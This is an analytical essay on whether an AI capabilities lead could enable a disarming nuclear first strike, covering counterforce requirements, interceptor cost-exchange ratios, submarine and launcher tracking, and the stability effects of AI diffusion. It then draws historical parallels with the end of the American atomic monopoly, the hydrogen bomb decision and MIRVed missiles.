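An attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they are used is called a counterforce strike. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what the attacker would have to do, all at the same time:

1. Prevent launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an attack, before the first enemy warhead lands.
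2. Find the rival's missile submarines and destroy them within minutes.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles.
4. Hit its hardened silos almost directly. Their positions are known, but they can fire faster than anything else.
5. Intercept whatever the rival still manages to launch.
6. Overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Even a perfect strike with Cold War weapons would have killed tens of millions of people through fallout.

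A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. In that time the rival's leaders have to receive the warning, work out what is happening and order a launch, and their retaliatory missiles have to clear their silos. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that submarines close to the coast could hit inland silos in about ten minutes. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond. Suitable submarines and missiles already exist, so an attacker needs little help from AI to strike this quickly.

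A rival hides more of its nuclear forces when it is on alert. In peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so an attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. In a crisis the launchers disperse and more submarines leave port. A surprise attack is therefore technically easiest in peacetime, though that is also when a government has the least reason to risk one.

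The strike also has to succeed almost completely. The next table is for a rival with 600 warheads, about as many as the Pentagon estimated China had in 2025.

| Destroyed before launch | Share of the rest intercepted | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 60 |
| 90% | 50% | 30 |
| 90% | 90% | 6 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 on average |

Even in the last row, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one warhead arrives, if each warhead's chance of arriving is independent of the others. In practice the attacker's failures would come in clusters. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could make an otherwise perfect strike fail. The United States now has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting, according to Pimpale. If each were fired at a different warhead, they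 would stop about 24 of the 60 in the first row.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale thinks that cost, rather than physics, has kept a successful strike out of reach. His argument has four premises:

1. By the mid-2030s, AI can do most of the intellectual work in engineering.
2. This makes military hardware far cheaper to develop and build.
3. Only the state that leads in AI gets these savings.
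4. The leader can then neutralise a nuclear weapon for less than its rival pays to add one.

The fourth premise is about the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, building more interceptors becomes worthwhile. The table applies both interceptor prices, and one in between, to a rival that adds 100 missiles for $100 million.

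| Price of an interceptor | Cost of countering 100 missiles | Leader's spending per dollar of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | $10 |
| $1 million | $100 million | $1 |
| $100,000 | $10 million | 10 cents |

The last row requires prices to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which is enough only for the middle row, where the two sides spend equally. In his longer assessment, he mentions a fall of several orders of magnitude, and his argument depends on that larger figure.

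The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. At today's 55 per cent accuracy, the leader would need six interceptors for a 99 per cent chance of stopping a missile. At $100,000 each, they would cost $600,000, which is still less than the missile. But if the missile also released nine convincing decoys, firing just one interceptor at each object would cost $1 million, which would eliminate the leader's advantage.

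Interceptors in orbit also circle the Earth, so most of them are in the wrong place at any given moment. If one in fifty is within reach of the rival's missile fields, the leader needs fifty more interceptors for every extra missile the rival can launch from there in a single salvo. Those fifty would cost $5 million even at the lowest price in the table. Pimpale allows for a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each and $10 billion at $100,000 each. Whether it is affordable depends almost entirely on how far the price falls.

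### How much cheaper AI could make weapons

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Pimpale observes that AI has improved at roughly the same rate in many fields and that AI companies are already training models in electrical engineering and 3D design.

He supports the second premise with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could plausibly do most of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers production and launches, which combine physical labour, office work and purchased parts.

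If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale replies that the price of parts includes a lot of intellectual labour too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Manufacturers sell so few that the price of each one includes a large share of the design and testing costs.

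This argument is good for star trackers but weaker for interceptors. A military that ordered 100,000 interceptors would already pay very little per interceptor for design. Most of the remaining price would be for materials, factories and launches, on which better design software saves less. Pimpale also accepts that AI would stop speeding up development once engineers could not run experiments any faster.

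A scientific breakthrough could change the balance more than cheaper manufacturing. Pruet and colleagues give an example in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030, while the United States is still introducing its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that boat retires.

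The tenfold figure is hypothetical, but researchers are working on the underlying methods. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and AI may help separate that disturbance from the background noise. Superconducting sensors detect it very well, and would be much easier to deploy if they worked at higher temperatures. When Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026, AI showed promise in the search for suitable superconductors, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

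### Finding forces that are trying to hide

Pimpale's plan for finding submarines uses three tools. Radar satellites would look for the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Other satellites would use pulses of light, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would detect it only now and then.

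The sea makes submarines difficult to track. Winter-Levy explains that seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that underwater drones are small, short of power and struggle to communicate. Tracking a fleet with them would take advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

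Mobile launchers are easier to see, and AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them. But a launcher can move between being detected and the warhead arriving. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was detected, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is more than twice as large. The attacker therefore has to track the launcher continuously and send corrections to a weapon already in flight, or use many more warheads.

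Driving faster is one of several cheap countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest that Russia and China could also hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers and have the real ones transmit less. At sea, a navy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A state doesn't need the best AI to do any of this, which weakens Pimpale's claim that a lagging country would struggle to respond. He replies that a leader with better AI could find ways around each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent new ones. That is plausible when the leader only has to change software, but replacing a satellite can take much longer than building a decoy truck out of plywood.

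AI may even help the side hiding its weapons more than the side looking for them. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. An article in War on the Rocks describes how a military could arrange decoys, false signals and real equipment into patterns that neither people nor machines can interpret. Rehman, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine and fake images inserted into an enemy's satellite feed. He expects any lead by either side to be short-lived and hard to assess while it lasts.

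The United States has had such leads before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike. But Pimpale reports that the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and that many Americans then believed it could nearly disarm the Soviet Union. A secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

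### How sure an attacker would have to be

A state can't rehearse a disarming strike. It can test a sensor on its own submarines, but it can't practise attacking all of the enemy's at once. Testing a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of that network, which is very secret. Nikita Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as certain. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not reliable enough to justify the risk.

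Cutting off the rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the authority to launch if its leaders were dead. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit.

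Experts disagree about whether an attack on a nuclear arsenal has to destroy every weapon to be useful. Under the traditional theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long followed a different approach, damage limitation, which holds that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. On this view, AI could make American threats more credible long before it could guarantee the destruction of every enemy weapon. The disagreement matters because AI is much more likely to increase the share of weapons an attacker can destroy than to let the attacker destroy all of them.

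Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could also make leaders more willing to attack. A warhead that lands within a few metres of a silo can be much smaller, and he estimates that deaths could fall from millions to tens of thousands. But this estimate leaves out deaths in the attacker's own cities if the plan goes wrong, and that risk is probably the larger obstacle to an attack.

### How long the lead would have to last

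The third premise, that only the leader gets cheaper weapons, depends on how quickly AI capabilities spread. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would take two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike. China is four to eight months behind the United States in AI. If that lag continued, China would match the engineering AI the United States started with long before the Americans finished building, and could use it to design better decoys, quieter submarines and cheaper missiles.

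The American advantage is larger than the lag suggests if AI progress accelerates, or if China has too few chips to run its models on hundreds of engineering projects at once. But a lead of a few months is a poor basis for a construction programme that takes years, and Pimpale himself says a smaller lead makes a decisive advantage harder to gain.

A breakthrough in software could arrive much faster. Winter-Levy contrasts building satellites and interceptors, which a rival would see, with better analysis of intelligence the United States already collects. China might not notice that American analysts could suddenly track its launchers, so it would have no reason to hide them differently. Danger arises when one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt, which could happen because takeoff is very rapid or because the threatened government is slow.

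### The effects of fear alone

If a government believes that its rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces, it will try to protect them, and some ways of doing so make an accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect such a state to build more warheads, move its launchers faster, give junior officers more authority to fire, and remove steps from its launch procedures. Pimpale adds that rivals would rely more on launch on warning and might threaten each other's satellites. Governments could take these steps years before anyone built a large constellation of interceptors.

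The false alarm of 1983 shows the danger of hurrying. Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from a cloud as an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz points out that an AI warning system would have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there is no data from real ones, and that officers who trusted it too much might not question its warnings the way Petrov questioned his computer's.

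Horowitz argues that whether a state automates its nuclear response depends mainly on how confident it is that its forces would survive an attack. A confident state can take time to check a warning and has little reason to automate, while a state that fears losing its forces may accept the risk. He also argues that fear won't always lead to recklessness, because militaries want weapons that work and that they control, and leaders dislike giving away decisions about nuclear war. AI could also give leaders more time to think if it detected a real launch sooner.

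China has become more ready to launch nuclear weapons quickly, though AI was not necessarily the reason. Pimpale reports that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and that it has invested heavily in early-warning satellites and radars. A Chinese military document explicitly allows a launch after China confirms an attack but before the warheads land. Russia announced a similar policy in 2024. Any new fear of American AI would therefore affect countries that have already shortened the time they have to correct a mistake.

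Rehman expects doubts about the nuclear balance to encourage arms races and more aggressive spying, but thinks they may also make a first strike less attractive, because the attacker can't be sure it would work. A state that fears for its weapons assumes its rival's AI is good enough to threaten them, while the rival, if it is considering an attack, has to assume that its AI might fail. Deterrence can therefore survive even as the risk of an accident rises.

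Lonergan stresses that deterrence depends on what the adversary perceives, and AI makes accurate perception harder. A state can parade a missile or test it in view of the other side's satellites, but it will have much more trouble showing how good an algorithm is without revealing how to defeat it. Boasting about AI wonder weapons is therefore risky, because a rival can't easily tell an empty boast from a true one. Rehman warns of this risk, as do Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

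### Whether diffusion repairs the problem

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that adversaries may be able to restore the balance with the same technologies that threaten stability. Spreading AI to the weaker side could help it protect its own forces, but may also help it find the other side's. The effect on stability depends on which of the two AI does better.

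Suppose each side has 200 warheads, and 40 of them would normally survive a first strike. If AI helps one state find the other side's warheads, only 4 of those would survive. If it helps the state hide its own warheads, 120 of them would survive. The table shows how many warheads each state would face in retaliation if it struck first. All the figures are invented.

| | AI favours finding | AI favours hiding |
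|---|---|---|
| Only the leader has it | Leader faces 4, follower faces 40 | Leader faces 40, follower faces 120 |
| Both have it | Each faces 4 | Each faces 120 |

If AI helps states hide their nuclear forces more than it helps rivals find them, the situation is fairly safe even when only the leader has the AI, because the follower's deterrent is as strong as before. It becomes safer still if the AI spreads to the follower.

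If AI helps more with finding nuclear weapons than with hiding them, its spread ends the leader's monopoly on finding them without making the follower's weapons any safer. Each side can then disarm the other by striking first, and both know it. Thomas Schelling called this danger the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Even if neither side wants a war, each may strike because it thinks the other is about to.

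A small calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Say that being struck first costs a state 100, while striking first costs it 5 if 4 warheads come back and 80 if 40 do. Waiting costs nothing unless the rival attacks. A state that cares only about limiting its losses should then strike first if

chance that the rival attacks × 100 > cost of retaliation

If 40 of the rival's warheads would survive a first strike, the state should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. If only 4 would survive, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. When only the AI leader can find the other side's weapons, only the leader has this low threshold. Once both sides can, both have the low threshold, and each has to worry that a false alarm will convince the other that an attack is more than 5 per cent likely. In this case, parity means the leader can no longer safely threaten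 its rival, but it also makes it easier for a crisis to turn into an unplanned war.

Missile defence can have the same effect. If each side in the example could intercept 40 warheads, 160 of the 200 in a full attack would still get through. But a state that struck first and left its rival with only 40 warheads could intercept them all. Good interceptors on both sides therefore give an advantage to whichever strikes first, unless each side also has enough weapons that would survive a first strike to get past the other's defences.

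Different columns of the table may apply on land and at sea. The United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and it has no mobile land-based launchers. Better tracking would therefore mainly threaten China and Russia on land and the United States at sea. The Chinese military has repeatedly asked suppliers for ways to find submarines, and Rehman notes that Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow waters. If diffusion helped China do this, it would weaken the American deterrent without making Chinese launchers any harder to find.

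The low cost of hiding launchers also makes diffusion less useful as a remedy. If China can protect its launchers with netting, decoys and tunnels, it doesn't need the best American AI to do so. It would need advanced AI much more to find submarines by combining data from thousands of sensors. General diffusion could therefore add more to China's ability to attack than to its ability to survive an attack. The main exceptions are cyber defence, where protecting a command network from the best AI may require AI that is nearly as good, and the more elaborate kinds of deception that Geist and Rehman describe.

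Shared vulnerability might at least make arms control easier. Pimpale notes that a treaty could limit interceptors, surveillance satellites or the computing power used for military research, but that the leading country has no incentive to sign one if only its rival would benefit. Once both countries could find each other's submarines, both would gain from limits on tracking them. They would still have to agree on how to verify those limits, and software improvements are much harder to count than interceptors or satellites.

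## What happened when the American atomic monopoly ended

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those four years only the United States had the bomb, and both countries expected the monopoly to end. Historians have since read many of the secret papers on both sides, so this case shows more clearly than any other what happens when a dangerous capability spreads to a rival.

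### What the spies and the Smyth Report were worth

The first Soviet bomb copied an American design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, said that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, chose to copy the design because they were under pressure to be quick. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway recalls hearing this from Khariton.

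Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave the same range for Fuchs alone, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years.

Former Soviet intelligence officers later claimed much more of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the idea that spies rather than physicists produced it. Both the officers and the physicists had reputations to defend, but they disagree mostly about credit, and espionage could still have saved the Soviet program a year or so.

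If spying saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, it shortened the American monopoly by between a tenth and a third. ChinaTalk estimates that copying has a larger effect in AI, roughly halving China's lag.

A shortage of uranium limited how much time the spies could save the Soviet Union. In August 1945 its leaders didn't know where they would get enough. Khariton helped to find a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on the first Soviet experimental reactor, so the find may have saved as much time as the spies did. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

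Soviet officials also wasted some of what they stole. In October 1941 they received a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the intelligence services, suspected a trap, so nobody acted on the report. Stalin ordered a small research project almost a year later.

Secrecy inside the project caused further waste. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let two physicists see stolen data on how readily two forms of hydrogen fuse. Goncharov recounts in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that officials refused to show them the documents but sent them the numbers, without the source, on 27 April. An American journal had published similar data twelve days earlier.

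The US government itself gave away a good deal in the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, published days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report revealed which ways of producing bomb material had worked but left out most of the engineering. Soviet translators compared its editions closely. Their version included a sentence the Americans had removed from a later edition, about an unexpected effect that nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from working. It is hard to say how much time the report saved the Soviets, because spies were supplying much of the same information.

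The bombing of Hiroshima probably did more to advance the Soviet bomb program than any document. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for about 400 more staff. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. The bombing proved that the weapon worked and gave him an urgent reason to want one. No secrecy rule could have prevented either effect.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

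In October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. The analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949 and, according to Burr, again on 20 September, three weeks after it.

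The analysts' main mistake was to trust the uranium shortage too much. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and pre-war surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Then an informant at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons could yield up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore for that much uranium, and kept their forecast.

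Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a Soviet bomb later. Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, while several physicists who knew less about the uranium supply guessed five or six. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles but failed to foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would overcome them. Gallagher, McDonnell and Rovner, in *Book Review Roundtable*, discuss the historian Vince Houghton's different explanation for why the United States underestimated the Soviets, which is that it had dismantled its wartime system for atomic intelligence.

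Americans now think about China's supply of chips much as they once thought about the Soviet supply of uranium. The uranium shortage slowed the Soviets, but for less time than the people enforcing it expected. Analysts who judge Chinese AI mainly by counting chips could also overestimate how long a shortage will delay China.

After the test, the Americans began to overestimate Soviet capabilities instead. Within weeks, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return. In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs by the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953.

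### From the Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb

According to Burr, Soviet leaders kept their atomic test secret partly because they feared that news of it would make the Americans speed up their own nuclear weapons work. But on 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the test, and President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September.

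The Atomic Energy Commission then reviewed its whole programme, including the hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and the commission expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* reports that there had been little support for building one. Truman had apparently not heard of the idea before early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

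The commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed developing the hydrogen bomb at the end of October 1949. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, and the other two wanted it to do so only if the Soviet Union made the same promise. The commissioners then voted three to two against development, and their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), reported the vote to the president in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. Lilienthal argued that ordinary atomic bombs already deterred Moscow and that the new weapon would add nothing to American strength. Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, replied that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

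All five commissioners agreed that the arms race would intensify if both countries built the weapon. Truman nevertheless sided with the minority and announced on 31 January 1950 that work would go ahead.

The Soviet government had ordered a study of the hydrogen bomb in June 1948, after Fuchs supplied papers about American research. Beria made no decision on his scientists' June 1949 recommendations until Truman's announcement. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that a Soviet committee took up the question within four days, and that the government ordered the weapon's development on 26 February. Beria told Stalin that the Soviet Union needed the bomb because the Americans would have it.

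| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| Decision to develop a hydrogen bomb | 31 January 1950 | 26 February 1950 | Less than 1 month |
| First large thermonuclear test | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| First two-stage thermonuclear test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| First thermonuclear bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union first |

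In a two-stage bomb, an atomic explosion compresses a separate package of fusion fuel, and builders can make the bomb almost as powerful as they like. The American device of 1952 worked this way and released the energy of ten million tons of TNT, but it was far too big for an aircraft to carry. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was much weaker and used a simpler design, but an aircraft could carry it. The Soviet lag was therefore nine months if measured to this bomb, or three years if measured to the first Soviet two-stage bomb, tested in 1955.

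Fuchs's papers of 1948 described a device that used radiation from an atomic explosion to compress fusion fuel, which is the principle behind the two-stage bomb. The Soviet scientists thought his version too complicated and never analysed it. They worked out the principle themselves in the spring of 1954, after a huge American test convinced them that some effective design must exist, so on this point they learned more from the test than from the stolen papers.

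Without the Soviet atomic bomb, the American hydrogen bomb would probably have come later. If the Soviet test had happened in mid-1953, as the CIA forecast, and the United States had again taken five months to decide to build a hydrogen bomb, that decision would have come about a year after the date when it actually tested one.

The delay could easily have been shorter, however. Los Alamos had been studying the hydrogen bomb since the war, but the design it was pursuing in January 1950 did not work. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a working design in early 1951. They might have found it without Truman's order, though fewer people would have been working on the problem. Another crisis might also have persuaded Truman to give the order.

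The case is still good evidence that a leader may speed up when its rival draws closer. Truman's hydrogen bomb decision then spurred on the Soviet Union. On the day he made it, Truman also ordered the strategy review that became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which recommended massive military spending. By Holloway's figures, the United States had about 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953 and perhaps 5,000 in 1957.

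### Why the United States did not attack

Some of the spies seem to have believed that spreading the bomb would keep the peace. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) suggests that a few may have wanted a quick "balance of terror" to rule out a Western preventive war. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, later wrote that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

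The United States had the motive for preventive war that worries theorists of the commitment problem, because its advantage was large and certain to shrink. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that American officials and officers, particularly in the Air Force, discussed such a war much more seriously than most people had assumed.

Some American officials advocated preventive war in public. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, called for Americans to be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the speech. The next month the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered privately whether duty to future generations might require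 the United States to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

Much of this talk came after the monopoly ended. While it lasted, the United States had too few bombs to be confident of winning. It had 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee appointed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. According to Holloway, a later Russian study found that even the thousand bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have been enough.

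Officials also thought they could safely wait, because the first Soviet bomb was forecast for 1953. The leader in Bas and Coe's model can likewise miss its chance to attack by overestimating how long its rival will take. Many Americans would in any case have found an unprovoked attack repugnant, as officials acknowledged in NSC 68.

The American restraint is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It shows only that a state may hold back when it alone has a powerful new weapon but would still face a long war with heavy losses. A state that expected to win quickly and with few losses might act differently.

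Trachtenberg argues more broadly that the shifting balance affected American policy even though it didn't lead to a preventive war. In his account, American leaders avoided widening the Korean War in 1950 and 1951 partly because they felt weak, and became more willing to escalate as rearmament took effect.

### Berlin and Korea

The monopoly gave the United States less influence than some of its leaders had hoped. Holloway writes that Stalin's two priorities were to build a bomb quickly and to deny the Americans any diplomatic benefit from theirs. Stalin thought showing fear would only invite more threats.

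In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these aircraft weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The American bomb didn't deter the Berlin blockade, but it may have helped keep the crisis from becoming a war. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes without trying to shoot them down. But Stalin had other reasons for caution. His country was exhausted, and he didn't want a war for another twenty or thirty years.

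The Korean War began within a year of the monopoly's end. Burr says that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support Kim Il-sung's invasion of South Korea in June 1950. It can't have been the only reason, since the communists had won the civil war in China and most American troops had left Korea. The United States still had nearly 300 bombs, far more than the Soviet Union. But if Burr is right, even a small Soviet arsenal made a limited war more likely, and diffusion led to deaths long before it produced anything like a stable balance.

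### Missiles with several warheads

In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target. It had developed them largely to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A 1972 treaty strictly limited those defences, but the two countries did not agree to ban the new missiles. The Soviet Union deployed its own about five years after the Americans.

Missiles with several warheads make striking first more attractive. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, then with one warhead per missile it uses up two missiles for every one it destroys. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy five enemy missiles with one of its own.

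Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 of its heaviest type, with up to ten warheads each, enough to aim almost three warheads at every American silo. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability". Soviet planners had similar worries about accurate new American missiles such as the MX. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

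When this missile technology spread to the Soviet Union, the United States lost an advantage, but neither country's silos became safer. The spread of AI would have a similar effect if it helped both sides find each other's weapons. The spread of the missiles didn't lead to war, at least partly because both countries still had missile submarines. The Soviet Union might have developed the missiles without the American example, so the case is better evidence about the effects of two rivals having the same weapon than about the effects of copying.

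### How AI differs

Gordin considers the Soviet bomb by far easier to predict than artificial general intelligence. The Americans were watching one rival pursue one technology that they already understood. Even so, forecasters meant different things by "having a bomb", from knowing how to make one to being able to hit American cities. For AI, there is no agreed event comparable to the first test.

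An atomic test also leaves physical evidence. The American detection system raised 111 false alarms from natural causes before it picked up radioactive dust in September 1949, but analysts then confirmed within weeks that the dust came from a Soviet atomic test. A laboratory could train a dangerous AI model without releasing anything that an aircraft could collect. The leading country might therefore react much too late, or react to a breakthrough that hadn't happened.

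Governments owned the bomb programmes, and Truman could decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which had no civilian use. AI companies are already racing one another, so a closer foreign rival probably speeds up the leader less than it did in 1950. But no single official can stop AI development as easily as Truman could have declined to build the hydrogen bomb.

The Soviet Union needed about four years to get from its first test to producing bombs in quantity. With AI, a rival that had a model and enough chips could be running many copies of it within weeks. Copying could also save far more time than it did in the 1940s, because stolen weights are a finished model, whereas Fuchs handed over only a description of a bomb and the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors.

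Between 1945 and 1949 the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, even though the Soviets could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China could, so a preventive attack on it would be much more dangerous unless AI made a disarming strike possible.
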